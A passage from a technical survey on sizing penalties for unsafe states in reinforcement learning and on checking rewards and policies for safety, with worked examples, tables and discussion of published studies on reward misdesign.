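In a deterministic system, a policy that fixes one action for each state either fails within $n$ steps or starts repeating itself and never fails. A failing policy therefore incurs the penalty early enough to make its return negative, while a safe policy's return is at least zero. The designer can also tell from the sign of the best return whether any safe policy exists from the starting state.

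This simplicity makes the penalty very large. For the braking car, which has 33 states including the crash, the penalty is 971 instead of 3.6. Massiani and colleagues put their satellite on a grid of 401 by 301 points. With their reward for being near the right altitude, the penalty would have more than 26,000 digits, although 111 is enough.

### Diameter and controllability

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works in systems involving chance. They use no discounting and assume that every run ends, either at a safe goal or in an unsafe state. For them, a safe policy is one that makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible, so some risk may remain. Their Minmax penalty depends on two properties of the system:

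- The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, from any state and under any policy that is sure to end.
- The controllability $\kappa$ measures how much the choice of policy matters. For each pair of policies, the designer finds the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most. The smallest of these differences over all pairs is $\kappa$.

The penalty is the larger of $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,D/\kappa$ and $-R_{\min}$. A riskier policy can gain at most about $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,D$ in other rewards, and it raises the chance of an unsafe ending by at least $\kappa$ in some state. Taken literally, the definition makes $\kappa$ zero whenever two different policies are equally safe everywhere, as in a maze with two safe routes. The designer should therefore leave out such pairs when computing $\kappa$, since the proof does not need them.

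Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a four-state system called the chain-walk. From the start, one action leads to a middle state and the other to an unsafe state, but with probability $q$ each action has the other's effect. From the middle state, the system reaches the goal with probability $1-q$ at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Every step has a reward of $-1$, except the step into the unsafe state, where the penalty replaces it.

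The average cost of reaching the goal through the middle state is $1 + 1/(1-q)$. The optimal policy takes the safer action exactly when the penalty is larger than this cost.

| Slip probability $q$ | Diameter | Controllability | Minmax penalty | Penalty actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 11 |

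At a slip probability of 0.9, a penalty equal to the diameter would be too small. Any penalty above the Minmax value is enough in every row.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that the Minmax penalty is exact, meaning that any smaller penalty would make the optimal policy unsafe. Their own example contradicts this, because at a slip probability of 0.4, a penalty of 5 (half the Minmax value) still produces the safer policy. The claim also fails in any system where a safe goal is so much closer than the unsafe states that the shortest route is already safe.

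Comparing this penalty with the discounted ones requires a conversion. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024) explain in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* that discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the process ends at each step. The plant that fails after $T$ steps then has a diameter of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Its controllability is $\gamma^T$, because only that share of runs lasts long enough to fail. The random ending earns no reward, so the rewards range from 0 to 2.

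The next table gives every bound as a single penalty on entering the failure state, at a discount factor of 0.9.

| Bound | $T = 10$ | $T = 20$ | $T = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty actually needed | 8.7 | 62 | 1,920 |
| Safe value function threshold | 10.7 | 64 | 1,922 |
| Cost per step after failure, as published | 5.8 | 54 | 1,726 |
| Cost per step after failure, exponent corrected | 8.7 | 62 | 1,920 |
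| Number of states | 64 | 183 | 4,312 |
| Minmax penalty | 57 | 165 | 3,881 |

The bound based on the number of states does fairly well here only because the plant's runs leave few states unvisited.

### Experiments with computed penalties

Thomas and colleagues tested their penalty on four simulated robots: a hopper, an ant, a humanoid and a cheetah that must not touch the ground with its head. Their algorithm learns a model of the robot, trains the policy on 10-step runs simulated with that model, and recalculates $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. They used a discount factor of 0.99. With that factor, a single penalty of only 11 or 12 would be enough for rewards between 0 and 1.

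They ran each algorithm five times. Their plots show returns similar to or better than those of four model-free safe learning algorithms, with far fewer safety violations. Part of this advantage may come from having a model, so a comparison with the same algorithm at $C = 0$ is more informative. That version learned about as quickly but had more violations. When they set $C$ by hand, larger values reduced violations but slowed the growth of the return.

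Computing the diameter and the controllability would require examining every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during learning. They use the difference between the highest and lowest values the learner has estimated so far, which amounts to assuming a controllability of 1. In their first test, a robot on a grid received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal without entering lava and −0.1 for each step. A random move replaced one in four of its chosen moves. They averaged results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each and compared the learned penalty with fixed ones from 0 to 5. The robot entered the lava when the fixed penalty was small and learned slowly when it was large, while the learned penalty gave a good balance. As they raised the share of random moves from 0 to 0.5, the learned penalty grew. The failure rate also grew, because the robot started next to the lava.

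A harder test used a Safety Gym robot that had to reach a goal among hazards in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with any collision ending the episode. Over 10 runs, the learned penalty led to far fewer failures than an ordinary learning algorithm and two constrained ones with a cost limit of 0, but also to lower returns. In the original version of the task, where a collision does not end the episode, the learner incurred the penalty at every unsafe step. It was still safer than the others but struggled to earn rewards. The theory requires unsafe states to end the episode, so it does not cover this version.

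To calculate the penalty, Miller and colleagues replaced the number of states with the maximum length of a run, which was 150 steps for a cruise-control task and 400 for the others. With their discount factor of 0.995 and a maximum reward of 1, this gives penalties of about 420 and 1,490. The learned switching rules caused no violations in the test scenarios, and in most scenarios they used the untrusted controller more than existing methods did. In one task, the neural network learned a safe policy only after the researchers doubled the size of its layers. The penalty was already large enough to make the optimal policy safe, but training with the smaller layers had not found that policy.

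### When failure cannot be ruled out

If every policy carries some risk, the size of the penalty matters however high it is set. Suppose a plant can push, run carefully or idle, a failure ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.95.

| Setting | Output per step | Risk of failure per step | Optimal for penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 2 | 1% | below 94 |
| Careful | 1 | 0.1% | between 94 and 1,113 |
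| Idle | 0 | 0.01% | above 1,113 |

A penalty of 10,000 makes the plant stop producing to avoid a risk, even though idling does not remove that risk. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to systems with disturbances if the system can be kept within some region under every disturbance. If no such region exists, they expect a penalty to make the policy perform its task worse, and they suggest setting a limit on the risk instead.

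A large penalty can also keep a system in a region that is perfectly safe but useless. For the car with unreliable brakes, that means standing still. Starting from rest at distance 8, the car can move off and immediately brake with a crash probability of one in ten million. Yet at a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty above about 26 million keeps it from moving.

Reinhardt and colleagues describe an infinite penalty as the usual way to put hard constraints into an MDP. It works where some policy is certain to satisfy the constraints. If no policy can guarantee this, every action has an infinite expected cost, so the solver cannot distinguish actions that are likely to violate the constraints from those that are unlikely to.

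Miller and colleagues extend their bound to systems involving chance by dividing it by the probability of the least likely $n$-step path. If the least likely transition has a probability of 0.1, as with the slipping brakes, this can multiply the penalty by $10^{33}$. The result still applies only if some policy is certain to avoid failure.

Thomas and colleagues sketch a version that tolerates some risk. An action is acceptable if some later policy can keep the probability of failure below a limit $\alpha$. Any other action must lead to failure within $H$ steps with a probability of at least $q$. Their method yields a usable penalty only if $q\gamma^H > \alpha$. In systems with a gap between acceptable and unacceptable risks, $q$ can exceed $\alpha$. They overlook these systems when they remark that $q$ can never exceed $\alpha$, which would make the condition impossible to meet.

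Suppose acceptable actions carry a risk of failure below 1%, all others lead to failure within 10 steps at least half the time, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 124 then separates the two groups. Without such a gap in risk, an action just above the limit is almost as good as one just below it, so a penalty cannot reliably separate them.

### Penalizing lost states or a margin

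Since the delay before failure is what makes the required penalty so large, it helps to penalize something earlier. Massiani and colleagues recommend that if one unviable state leads to another, the designer should penalize the one that comes first. If the plant incurs its penalty on entering the first lost state, the penalty has to exceed

$$\frac{1-2\gamma^T}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

At a discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of 50 steps, this lowers the threshold from 1,920 to 11.

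A designer can use an early penalty without knowing the whole viable region. The viability algorithm removes only lost states, so a designer who has to stop it before it finishes can still penalize every state removed so far. These penalties cannot change the best safe policy, which never enters those states from a viable one. The penalty for failure itself then has to deter the remaining unsafe actions.

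Penalizing a margin is riskier, because the system can be in the margin and still be able to avoid failure. The operators of the braking car wanted it to stay at least three cells from the obstacle. Suppose it has stopped at distance 2 and cannot reverse. The penalty is 1 for each step in the margin and 50 for a crash, which ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.99. Standing still forever gives a total penalty of 100. Driving into the obstacle takes three steps and gives a total of about 51, so the optimal policy is to crash. The designer can prevent this by setting the crash penalty above 100, the total for staying in the margin forever, or by penalizing the margin only once, on entry.

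*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) sets such penalties by ranking undesirable outcomes and making each penalty a fixed multiple of the one below it. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a multiple of 50, the penalty is 5 for passing through an undesirable region, 250 for passing through a worse region or ending the run in an undesirable one, and 12,500 for the worst kind of ending. In a deterministic system, the multiple is the number of extra steps the system will take to avoid a region. Operators may find it easier to say how long a detour is acceptable than to choose a penalty for entering the margin.

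### Ending the run and charging for time

A failure that ends the run prevents all later rewards and costs. This makes failure less attractive if the steps earn rewards and more attractive if they have costs. Suppose a robot is 10 steps from its goal, each step costs 1, and it could fail in 2 steps instead, with a penalty of $p$. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 10 and failing costs $2 + p$, so the penalty must be above 8 to make reaching the goal the better choice. If an obstacle lengthens the route to 100 steps, the penalty must be above 98. A penalty that works on short test routes may therefore be too small for long ones.

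Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best way to control a dam that runs forever, but it can change the best behavior when runs can end. If the designer adds 1 to the robot's reward for each step, each step's reward becomes 0 and any penalty for failure is large enough. If the designer adds 2, each step's reward becomes 1, and the robot does best by avoiding both failure and the goal. Standard versions of some simulated walking robots include such an addition, called an "alive bonus". Thomas and colleagues removed it so that the reward for the task would not already encourage safety.

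A restart after failure raises the threshold, as it did for the two-setting plant. If the plant that fails after $T$ steps can restart at once, the penalty must exceed $(\gamma^{-T}-1)/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a delay of 50 steps, the penalty must be more than 65, whereas the plant needed no penalty when failure ended the run. Massiani and colleagues note that their theorem still holds if the system can continue after a failure, but with a higher threshold to account for the rewards it can collect afterwards.

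### Shaping rewards and reward monitors

Designers often add rewards to help a learning algorithm find a good policy sooner, which is known as reward shaping. The satellite's reward for being near the right altitude is an example, and it raised the required penalty to 111. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a form of shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state and adds to each reward

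$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the state before the step and $s'$ the state after it. Over a run, each potential is added once and subtracted once with the same discounted weight, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. The policy has no influence on that.

If runs can end, the potential must be 0 in every final state. Otherwise the last potential does not cancel and acts as an extra reward or penalty for ending there.

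Potential-based shaping cannot repair a penalty that is too small. Suppose the designer gives every lost state a potential of −100 to discourage the plant from leaving its limits. With a discount factor of 0.99, shaping adds −99 to the reward when the plant enters a lost state, 1 at each step from one lost state to another, and 100 when it enters the failure state. After discounting, these amounts cancel exactly, so a learner gets an earlier warning but the required penalty stays the same. A plain penalty on the first lost state does lower the required penalty, because no later reward cancels it.

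*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) generates rewards automatically from requirements written as temporal logic formulas. Its reward monitor is a small state machine that follows the run and produces a reward at each step. Each formula gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. For "always keep your distance", the monitor stores the lowest distance score so far. For "eventually reach the charger", it stores the highest score so far for closeness to the charger. The monitor's size grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

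This kind of monitor can record past events that an ordinary reward doesn't track, such as which pump ran last. In experiments, learners using graded scores did at least as well on their tasks as learners using true-or-false monitors, and better in some environments. Later rewards depend on the monitor's stored values, so an exact solver has to add them to the state, which can make a small model much larger.

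After a violation of a safety requirement, the monitor gives the same reward, zero or negative, for the rest of the run, so later good behaviour cannot make up for the violation. A negative value works like the per-step penalty of Thomas and colleagues. A value of zero deters violations only if the system would otherwise have earned a positive reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, a value of zero would keep the plant within its limits only if failure followed within six steps. If another part of the reward penalises each time step and the monitor's zero replaces the whole reward, the system can escape those penalties by violating the requirement.

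### Drawbacks of very large penalties

In the zero-risk case, any penalty above the threshold gives the same optimal policy, but Massiani and colleagues advise against using an enormous one with solvers that work numerically or learn by trial and error. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. A learner that has received a huge penalty may avoid everything nearby, including the safe route to its goal. Thomas and colleagues and Nangue Tasse and colleagues both observed slower learning with larger penalties, which is consistent with this concern.

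Rounding is another problem. Computers often store values as single-precision numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Near one billion, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 64 apart, so a difference of 1 in output disappears. Infinite values can break the calculation because zero times infinity is undefined in standard computer arithmetic, so an action with zero probability of failure may end up with no value. Miller and colleagues mention that an explicit formula for the penalty helps determine which number format a solver needs.

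Large penalties also magnify the effect of errors in the model. If a model estimated from data wrongly gives a safe action a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a penalty of one billion lowers the action's estimated value by 1,000 units.

Raising the discount factor is an alternative to a penalty when failure ends the run and steps earn rewards. Reinhardt and colleagues consider a process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.999998. With this factor, the plant that doubles its output before failing needs no penalty unless it takes more than about 39 years to fail. But value iteration may then need about 340,000 rounds to halve its error.

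If a model is small enough to solve exactly, the designer can start with one of the bounds, reduce the penalty until the optimal policy becomes unsafe, and then raise it again by a comfortable factor. For the braking car, this search would start at 18.7 and reach the limit at 3.6. A penalty of 10 would leave room for modest errors in the rewards without causing numerical problems.

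## Checking the reward before computing a policy

A reviewer can find some faults in a reward before anyone runs a solver. The simplest checks use only the numbers in the reward. For other checks, the reviewer adds up the rewards along a few example runs and compares the totals with the operators' judgments of those runs.

### Distance per crash

Suppose a self-driving car gets a reward of 1 for each kilometre and a penalty of 1,000 for a crash. If it drives 1,000 kilometres and then crashes, its total is 0, the same as if it had stayed parked. Driving therefore has a higher return than parking if the car crashes less than once every 1,000 kilometres. With a reward of $r$ per kilometre and a penalty of $C$, the break-even rate is one crash every $C/r$ kilometres.

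The optimal policy will not necessarily crash that often, because a policy that drives just as far without crashing has a higher return. But the ratio also determines when driving faster is worth more crashes. If a faster policy covers 2,000 more kilometres in a year and causes one more crash, it gains 2,000 in reward and loses 1,000. Operators who find that trade unacceptable need a crash penalty above 2,000.

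The ratio is only a rough guide when a failure has other consequences. In the two-setting plant, pushing causes one failure for every 100 extra units on average, but at a discount factor of 0.95 a penalty just above 81 is enough to make pushing the worse choice, because a failure also ends production.

### Service levels implied by inventory costs

Inventory managers face the same trade-off. Suppose a shop pays $h$ for each unit left over at the end of the day and $b$ for each unit it is short. One more unit of stock saves $b$ if demand exceeds the current stock and costs $h$ otherwise. If $F$ is the probability that the current stock is enough, the extra unit is worth having as long as $(1-F)\,b > F\,h$. The cheapest stock level is therefore the one at which

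$$F = \frac{b}{b+h}$$

Under the newsvendor equation from operations research, a shop will have enough stock on 90% of days if a shortage costs 9 times as much as a leftover, and on 99% of days if it costs 99 times as much. A manager who picks 9 to 1 because shortages seem much worse than leftovers is accepting a shortage on one day in ten.

If each unit also costs $c$ to buy and leftovers are worthless, the cost-minimizing probability of a shortage becomes $(c+h)/(b+h)$. This ratio also appears in *Matching Supply and Demand in Production-Inventory Systems* (2015). With $b = 9$ and $h = c = 1$, the shop runs out on 20% of days.

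A designer can thus start from a required service level and work back to a cost, at least in simple cases. *On the relationship between cost and service models for general inventory systems* (Van Houtum and Zijm, 2000) extends this to fairly general systems, including multi-stage ones. It matches each type of penalty cost with an equivalent service measure, and shows how to obtain an optimal policy for a service requirement from the optimal policies of a related cost model.

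The two kinds of model give different results if the designer matches a penalty with the wrong measure. Suppose customers want 10 units on 95% of days and 100 units on the rest. At a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the cheapest stock is 10 units. The shop then has enough on 95% of days but meets only 69% of total demand, because it is 90 units short on each busy day. This is far below what operators need if they asked for 90% of demand to be met.

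If the shop orders every other day, the newsvendor ratio fixes only the average chance of a shortage over the two days. A ratio of 9 to 1 makes that average 10%, but the chance could be 2% on the first day and 18% on the second. *A unified modeling approach for the static-dynamic uncertainty strategy in stochastic lot-sizing* (2013) covers orders that last for several periods. The designer can either charge for each unit short or require a minimum service level in every period, but only the minimum level caps the chance of a shortage on the last day before a delivery.

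The newsvendor equation also assumes that customers wait for goods that are out of stock. *Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems* (2021) shows that if customers leave instead, the best policy costs no more than if they waited. *Matching Supply and Demand in Production-Inventory Systems* shows that the two costs converge as the shortage penalty grows, so whether customers wait matters most when the penalty is small.

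Some designers combine a penalty with a minimum service level. *Optimal firm's policy under lead time-and price-dependent demand* (2017) studies a firm that promises a delivery time, pays for late deliveries and must deliver a minimum share of orders on time. The share it delivers on time is the larger of the required minimum and the level implied by its costs. A safety limit combined with a penalty works the same way. The limit has no effect if the penalty already implies a stricter level, but it may start to matter if someone later lowers the penalty.

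### Sanity checks on rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed the rewards in 19 publications that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning. They studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. They present eight checks that apply to any reward. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

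| Check | Result for the driving rewards |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving as well as measuring outcomes? | 13 of 19 clearly did, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does the reward rank runs as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| How much risk does the reward make worthwhile? | All 9 allowed more crashes than a drunk teenage driver causes |
| Do trained policies exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, but one team reported a mild one |
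| Does the reward leave out something that matters? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Does the reward count the same outcome twice? | No count; separate terms for crashes and repair bills would overlap |
| Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Does the publication describe the whole problem? | 9 of 10 left out details such as the discount factor |

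The ranking check compared two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second, but seven of the nine rewards for which Knox and colleagues could calculate the returns gave the first a higher return. A reward that counts only distance and crashes ranks the trips this way whenever $C/r$ is less than half the length of the trip.

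To measure the tolerance for risk, Knox and colleagues added a successful trip and looked for the success probability $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same return:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

There are then $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, and the crashed trip covers half the distance, so the car travels

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

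per crash. Suppose a trip is 10 km long and the returns are 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Then $p = 5/6$, which means five successful trips per crash, or 55 km. If these returns come from a reward of 1 per kilometre, the crash penalty must be 55, so $C/r$ gives the same answer. The longer formula is useful when the reward has other terms, such as a charge for time or for leaving the lane.

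For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-reported crashes. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would still score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, the normal rate for that age multiplied by 37, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but neither caveat comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

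These calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the publications discounted future rewards during training. A reviewer of a computed controller should repeat them with the solver's discount factor, because discounting may make a late crash count for very little.

One objection to stricter rewards is that a learner with a large crash penalty may stop moving because it does not yet drive well enough. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a better policy or gradually raise the penalty to its true value during training. An exact solver does not have this problem.

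Many of the rewards for driving style encouraged the car to stay near the middle of the lane, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. These rewards look harmless, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The team that reported a loophole had rewarded its car for staying in the middle of the track, and the car did so even where another path would have been better.

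*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general procedure for validating driving rewards. It also points out that some of the checks are impractical to do by hand, such as finding out whether a reward encourages unintended behaviour.

### Measuring agreement over many pairs

One wrongly ranked pair proves that a reward has a fault, but gives little idea of its extent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, count the agreements over many pairs of runs. Their trajectory alignment coefficient is

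$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

- $P$ is the number of pairs that the operators and the reward rank in the same order.
- $Q$ is the number of pairs that they rank in opposite orders.
- $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward.
- $Y_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only in the operators' opinion.

The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. A ranking can also include uncertain prospects, which the reward orders by expected return. Muslimani and colleagues use driving returns of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, and add a car that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on 10%. Its expected return is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, while people would probably rank it below. The other five of the six pairs agree, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6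 \approx 0.67$.

Ties reduce the coefficient less than reversals do. Suppose the owners of the hydroelectric dam rank three runs from best to worst: a steady water level with the turbine on, a steady level with the turbine off, and an overflow. The dam's reward does not count electricity, so the first two runs tie, and the coefficient is $2/\sqrt{2 \times 3} \approx 0.82$. If the reward had ranked those two runs in reverse, the coefficient would have been 0.33.

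A reward can get a coefficient of 1 and still fail to enforce the safety limit. If the designer lowers the return for a crash from −50 to −91, the car that crashes on 10% of trips has an expected return of −0.1. It now ranks below the parked car, and the coefficient rises to 1. But driving still has a higher expected return than parking if the car crashes on 9% of its trips. To check a limit of one crash in a million trips, the list has to include prospects with crash rates close to that limit. Recordings of single runs can't supply these rates, because each one shows only whether the car crashed on that run.

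Muslimani and colleagues prove that, over an infinite horizon, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the coefficient. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, if the two runs in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. However, shaping can reverse the ranking of short clips from a plant that runs forever if the clips end in states with different potentials.

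The runs should also differ. Muslimani and colleagues generate them with policies partly trained on different rewards, and suggest human demonstrations as another source. In their small test problem, coefficients from 12 runs correlated strongly with those from 1,200. A plant with rare but serious failures may need many more runs, or at least runs chosen more deliberately.

A computer could use ranked requirements like those of Berducci and Grosu to place every safe run above every unsafe one, and then order the safe runs by whether they reached the target. This would make it practical to compare thousands of runs without operators ranking each one by hand, although the formulas for the requirements could contain errors of their own.

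### Two trials with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. The participants chose between pairs of rewards for a grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent tries to minimize the time it spends hungry. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. When participants saw only the rewards, they picked the one that produced better policies in 65% of their choices. When they also saw the coefficient, they did so in 93% and reported less mental effort. The runs were ranked by the task's own score, so the trial could not show how well the coefficient works with a real expert's opinions.

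In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task, tuning the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips. Policies trained with the final rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of landings for the six participants who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who did not. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was also slow in both groups, which averaged 44 and 50 adjustments.

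The researchers then had an algorithm choose the weights, using a smooth approximation of the coefficient. There is a simpler method if the reward is a weighted sum of features and the expert is consistent. The return of a run is then $\sum_i w_i f_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its discounted total over the run. Each judgement that run A is better than run B becomes a linear inequality:

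$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl[f_i(A) - f_i(B)\bigr] > 0$$

A linear program can find weights that satisfy all the inequalities, or show that none exist. If none exist, the reward probably needs a new feature.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial-and-error tuning can produce a reward that works only under the conditions used to test it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) calls a reward overfitted if some other reward does worse under those conditions but better over a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments.

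Researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty task and ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger during training. Each reward assigned one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. A designer who found the best reward for one discount factor would therefore learn almost nothing about the best reward for the other. Some of this variation reflects how fast the agents learned, since the scores cover all of training, not just the final policy.

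Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm. The researchers then used value iteration to compute a policy from each final reward for every placement of food and water. For 53% of the participants, the policy was suboptimal in at least one placement. Because value iteration was almost exact, the errors came from the rewards rather than the search.

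The usual cause was that participants rated each state by how good it seemed and didn't add up the rewards over a run. One participant used the following values:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| neither | 1 |

The optimal policy was to stay at the water and never eat, even though each reward value looks sensible. In the hardest layout, the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that goes to the food can eat for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, which earns about 10. It then loses about 9 walking back to the water hungry and thirsty. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on most steps without making this trip. Adding up the rewards along these two runs would have exposed the error in a few minutes.

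Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that performed much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With an exact solver, the result doesn't depend on a learning algorithm, but a reward can still suit only one discount factor or layout. The reviewer should repeat the checks whenever the discount factor or layout changes.

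### Comparing a reward with the designer's expectations

All the checks so far assume that somebody can say which runs are better. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts instead from what the designer expects the system to do. An expectation is a limit on how often the system visits certain states, with later visits discounted. For example, "never crash" means a frequency of 0 for the crash state. The designer accepts a reward if, given their beliefs about the system, every policy the solver might choose will meet all the expectations. The reward is misspecified if some optimal policy in the real system breaks one of them.

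By this definition, a reward can be misspecified because the designer is wrong about how the machine behaves. Suppose the designer of the braking car believes that its brakes always work, and sets a crash penalty of 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. The optimal policy never crashes if the brakes never slip, but if they slip one time in ten, the optimal policy still drives, with a small risk of crashing, so the reward is misspecified.

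Sometimes no reward both looks right to the designer and produces the right behaviour in the real system. In an example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the designer has confused the two, so any reward the designer would accept leads the machine to press the wrong switch. Asking the designer which state the machine should reach avoids the problem.

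Their method works out the possible expectations from the reward and a model of the designer's beliefs. It solves two linear programs for each state:

- One program finds the highest frequency with which any optimal policy visits the state. If this is 0, the designer may have wanted to forbid the state.
- The other looks for an optimal policy that never visits the state. If there is none, the designer may have wanted the system to go there.

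Another linear program then searches for a policy in the real model that avoids every state on the first list and visits every state on the second. If no such policy exists, the method queries the designer about the states that cause the conflict. As printed, the program only requires desired states to be visited with a frequency of at least zero, which is true of every policy. The constraint should require a small positive frequency instead.

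Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 cells. It needed 1 to 15 queries on average and took less than five minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, produced policies that violated one to six expectations on average. The test conditions were favourable because the method had an exact model of the designer's beliefs and a simulated user who answered every question correctly. Few real designers could write down their beliefs as transition probabilities. But a reviewer can still list the states that the reward seems to rule out and ask whether the designer meant to forbid them or just assumed that the machine would never reach them.

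### Runs that nobody listed

A reward can rank every run on a list correctly and still have an unsafe optimal policy. Take again the plant that doubles its output by leaving its limits but later fails, with a penalty of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.9, and suppose that it fails sooner the further it goes outside. The operators rank five runs, from best to worst:

| Run | Return |
|---|---|
| stays within the limits | 10 |
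| leaves and fails after 40 steps | 4.9 |
| leaves and fails after 30 steps | −23 |
| leaves and fails after 20 steps | −104 |
| leaves and fails after 10 steps | −336 |

The reward matches the operators' judgments on all ten pairs, so the coefficient is 1. But a policy under which the plant goes only slightly outside its limits and fails after 50 steps has a return of 14.7. A solver will find that policy, although it is certain to destroy the plant.

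A list of runs can omit loopholes in the same way. Knox and colleagues describe agents that circle to collect a progress reward repeatedly and never reach their goal. A designer who ranks only a direct trip, a slow trip and a crash will not notice this fault, because none of those runs includes circling.

A longer list helps, but it cannot be complete, because a plant with two settings has about $10^{30}$ possible sequences over 100 steps. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on reward hacking points to the same difficulty, since two rewards can agree on a finite set of policies but disagree once the set includes all the policies in between.

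*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* suggests using programs that automatically search for critical driving scenarios, which could supply some of the missing runs. The most useful run to add comes from the optimal policy itself, because the solver searches all possible policies for the highest return, including those nobody thought to list.

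## Checking the policy against the safe region and repairing the reward

Once the solver has produced a policy, a reviewer can measure what it does. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state. Each criterion then has a definite value from each starting state.

### Calculating the risk of one policy

The racing car is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose slow driving in a warm car overheats the engine once in a hundred steps and otherwise leaves it cool or warm with equal probability. If the car drives fast when cool and slowly when warm, its Markov chain is:

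| From | To cool | To warm | To overheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| cool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| warm | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| overheated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let $t_c$ and $t_w$ be the average number of steps before the engine overheats, starting cool and starting warm. Each equals one step plus the average number of steps that remain:

$$t_c = 1 + 0.5\,t_c + 0.5\,t_w, \qquad t_w = 1 + 0.495\,t_c + 0.495\,t_w$$

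The solution is $t_c = 201$ and $t_w = 199$.

A criterion with a deadline needs a calculation that works backwards. Teichteil-Königsbuch, in *Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2012), gives the general form. Let $h_n(s)$ be the probability of failing within $n$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 in a failure state, $h_0$ is 0 everywhere else, and for the remaining cases

$$h_n(s) = \sum_{s'} T^{\pi}(s,s')\,h_{n-1}(s')$$

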